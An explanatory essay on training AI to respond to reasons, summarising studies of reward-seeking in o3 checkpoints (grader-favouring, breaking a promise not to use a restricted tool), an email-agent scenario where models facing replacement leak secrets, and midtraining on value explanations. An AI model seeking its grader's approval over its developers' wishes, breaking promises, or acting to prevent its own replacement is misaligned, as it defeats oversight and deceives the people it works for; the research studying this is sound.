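Engineers who want a machine to respond to reasons have to train it. In reinforcement learning, they score its behaviour and strengthen whatever led to high scores. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) applies philosophical work on reasons to machines trained this way. In its example, an agent chooses between buying a plane ticket and donating to Doctors Without Borders. The agent responds fittingly if it donates because people are dying, but not if it donates the same amount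 because most doctors have brown eyes or because donating makes it look good.

Knoks and Slavkovik treat reasons as features of a situation that count for or against an act. A reward function assigns a number to an act together with the situations before and after it. All three donors could get the same number, so the reward alone does not teach an agent which feature to respond to. They also criticise training on human feedback because the resulting agent can offer no real justification for what it does beyond having maximised its reward.

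Like the donor who wants to look good, a current AI model may learn to do whatever it believes its grader (the automated process that scores its work) will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeker behaves like a model that pursues what they intended. To tell the two apart, the researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader.

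They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain feature, such as a harmless style of writing code, and that the users or developers prefer its opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

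grader gap = (rate of the feature when the grader favours it and the other party opposes it) − (rate of the feature when the grader opposes it and the other party favours it).

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The gap, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose during the run. It changed relatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, so the models were not just becoming more obedient to authorities in general.

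Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it could not finish its task without that tool. In the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the researchers report how often it broke the promise:

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
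|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the first column, the documents also taught the model that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, so the later version usually did what it thought the grader wanted even though it knew its developers wanted otherwise. Given the 87%, it is hard to describe this model as responding to the fact that it had made a promise, although the 9% alone would look like good character.

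Højmark and colleagues note that the earlier version broke far fewer promises after reading either set of documents than before, perhaps because both sets made honesty more prominent. This affects the individual rates more than the gap between them. The measure also behaved as it should on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for reward, where the average gap for one coding style rose from 33 points to 86. The test does not show why a model seeks the grader's approval, which could be for its own sake or as a way to avoid modification and protect some other goal.

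The results suggest a difficulty for Bostrom's proposal. Suppose designers try to train a machine to do whatever is good by rewarding acts that human judges consider good. A machine that pursues the judges' approval scores as well as one that pursues the good when the judges are right, and better when they are wrong. The training would therefore favour pursuing approval most strongly in the cases where the designers had hoped to learn something from the machine.

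### Teaching a model the reasons for a rule

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec and based it on five values. Under these, models should serve what people intend, do as little harm as they can, be honest and open, respect people's freedom to make their own choices, and show care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a case. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company is exploring new training methods to help models learn these values, and that it acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

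None of these particular values is an instruction to do whatever is good. The document also limits what a model may do with its own view of what is best. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision. Mowshowitz contrasts this reliance on principles and rules with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's document for its Claude models.

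In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether explaining the reasons for a model's intended behaviour changes what it learns. They gave two copies of a small model different documents about the same cheese preferences. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to valuing affordability, and the other's to attachment to America. They then trained both copies on identical conversations in which a speaker expressed these preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The copy given the affordability explanation went on to favour cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

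The researchers then tested the method in a more serious scenario, where models acted as a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and can try to prevent this, for instance by leaking secrets. Training on documents that explain why a model should not put its own survival first, then on examples of good behaviour, reduced the rate of harmful acts from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on the examples alone, even with written reasoning included, reduced it only to 48% and 14%.

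In a further comparison, two models trained on five rules alone reinterpreted them to justify doing harm in 20% and 6% of cases. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules cut these rates to 2% and 0%, while adding more detailed rules instead cut them to 12% and 2%. Explanations therefore seem to help a model apply a rule in the intended spirit, more than extra detail does.

The cheese experiment also shows why results like these cannot settle whether value is real. The two copies learned different values equally readily, and they would have done so whether or not affordability is worth caring about. A similar document might well have taught a model to see paperclips as the point of every rule. Agony could still be bad in itself even if training produced only reward-seekers. And if training reliably produced kind machines, an antirealist could say that engineers had copied human sympathy.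 The experiments measure which considerations a trained model responds to, but the people who write the documents first have to judge whether those considerations are good reasons.

It is also uncertain how long such lessons last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, including why they rejected the alternative, and another on the same number about AIs that choose badly. Both models then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding. The first gave better answers to questions much like the documents, but on more realistic tasks the two hardly differed on average. Those documents described fictional AIs, whereas Li and colleagues' documents explained the principles the model itself was supposed to follow, which may be why theirs worked better. But Li and colleagues did not then put their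 models through a long run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training during which o3 came to give more weight to its grader than to its promise.
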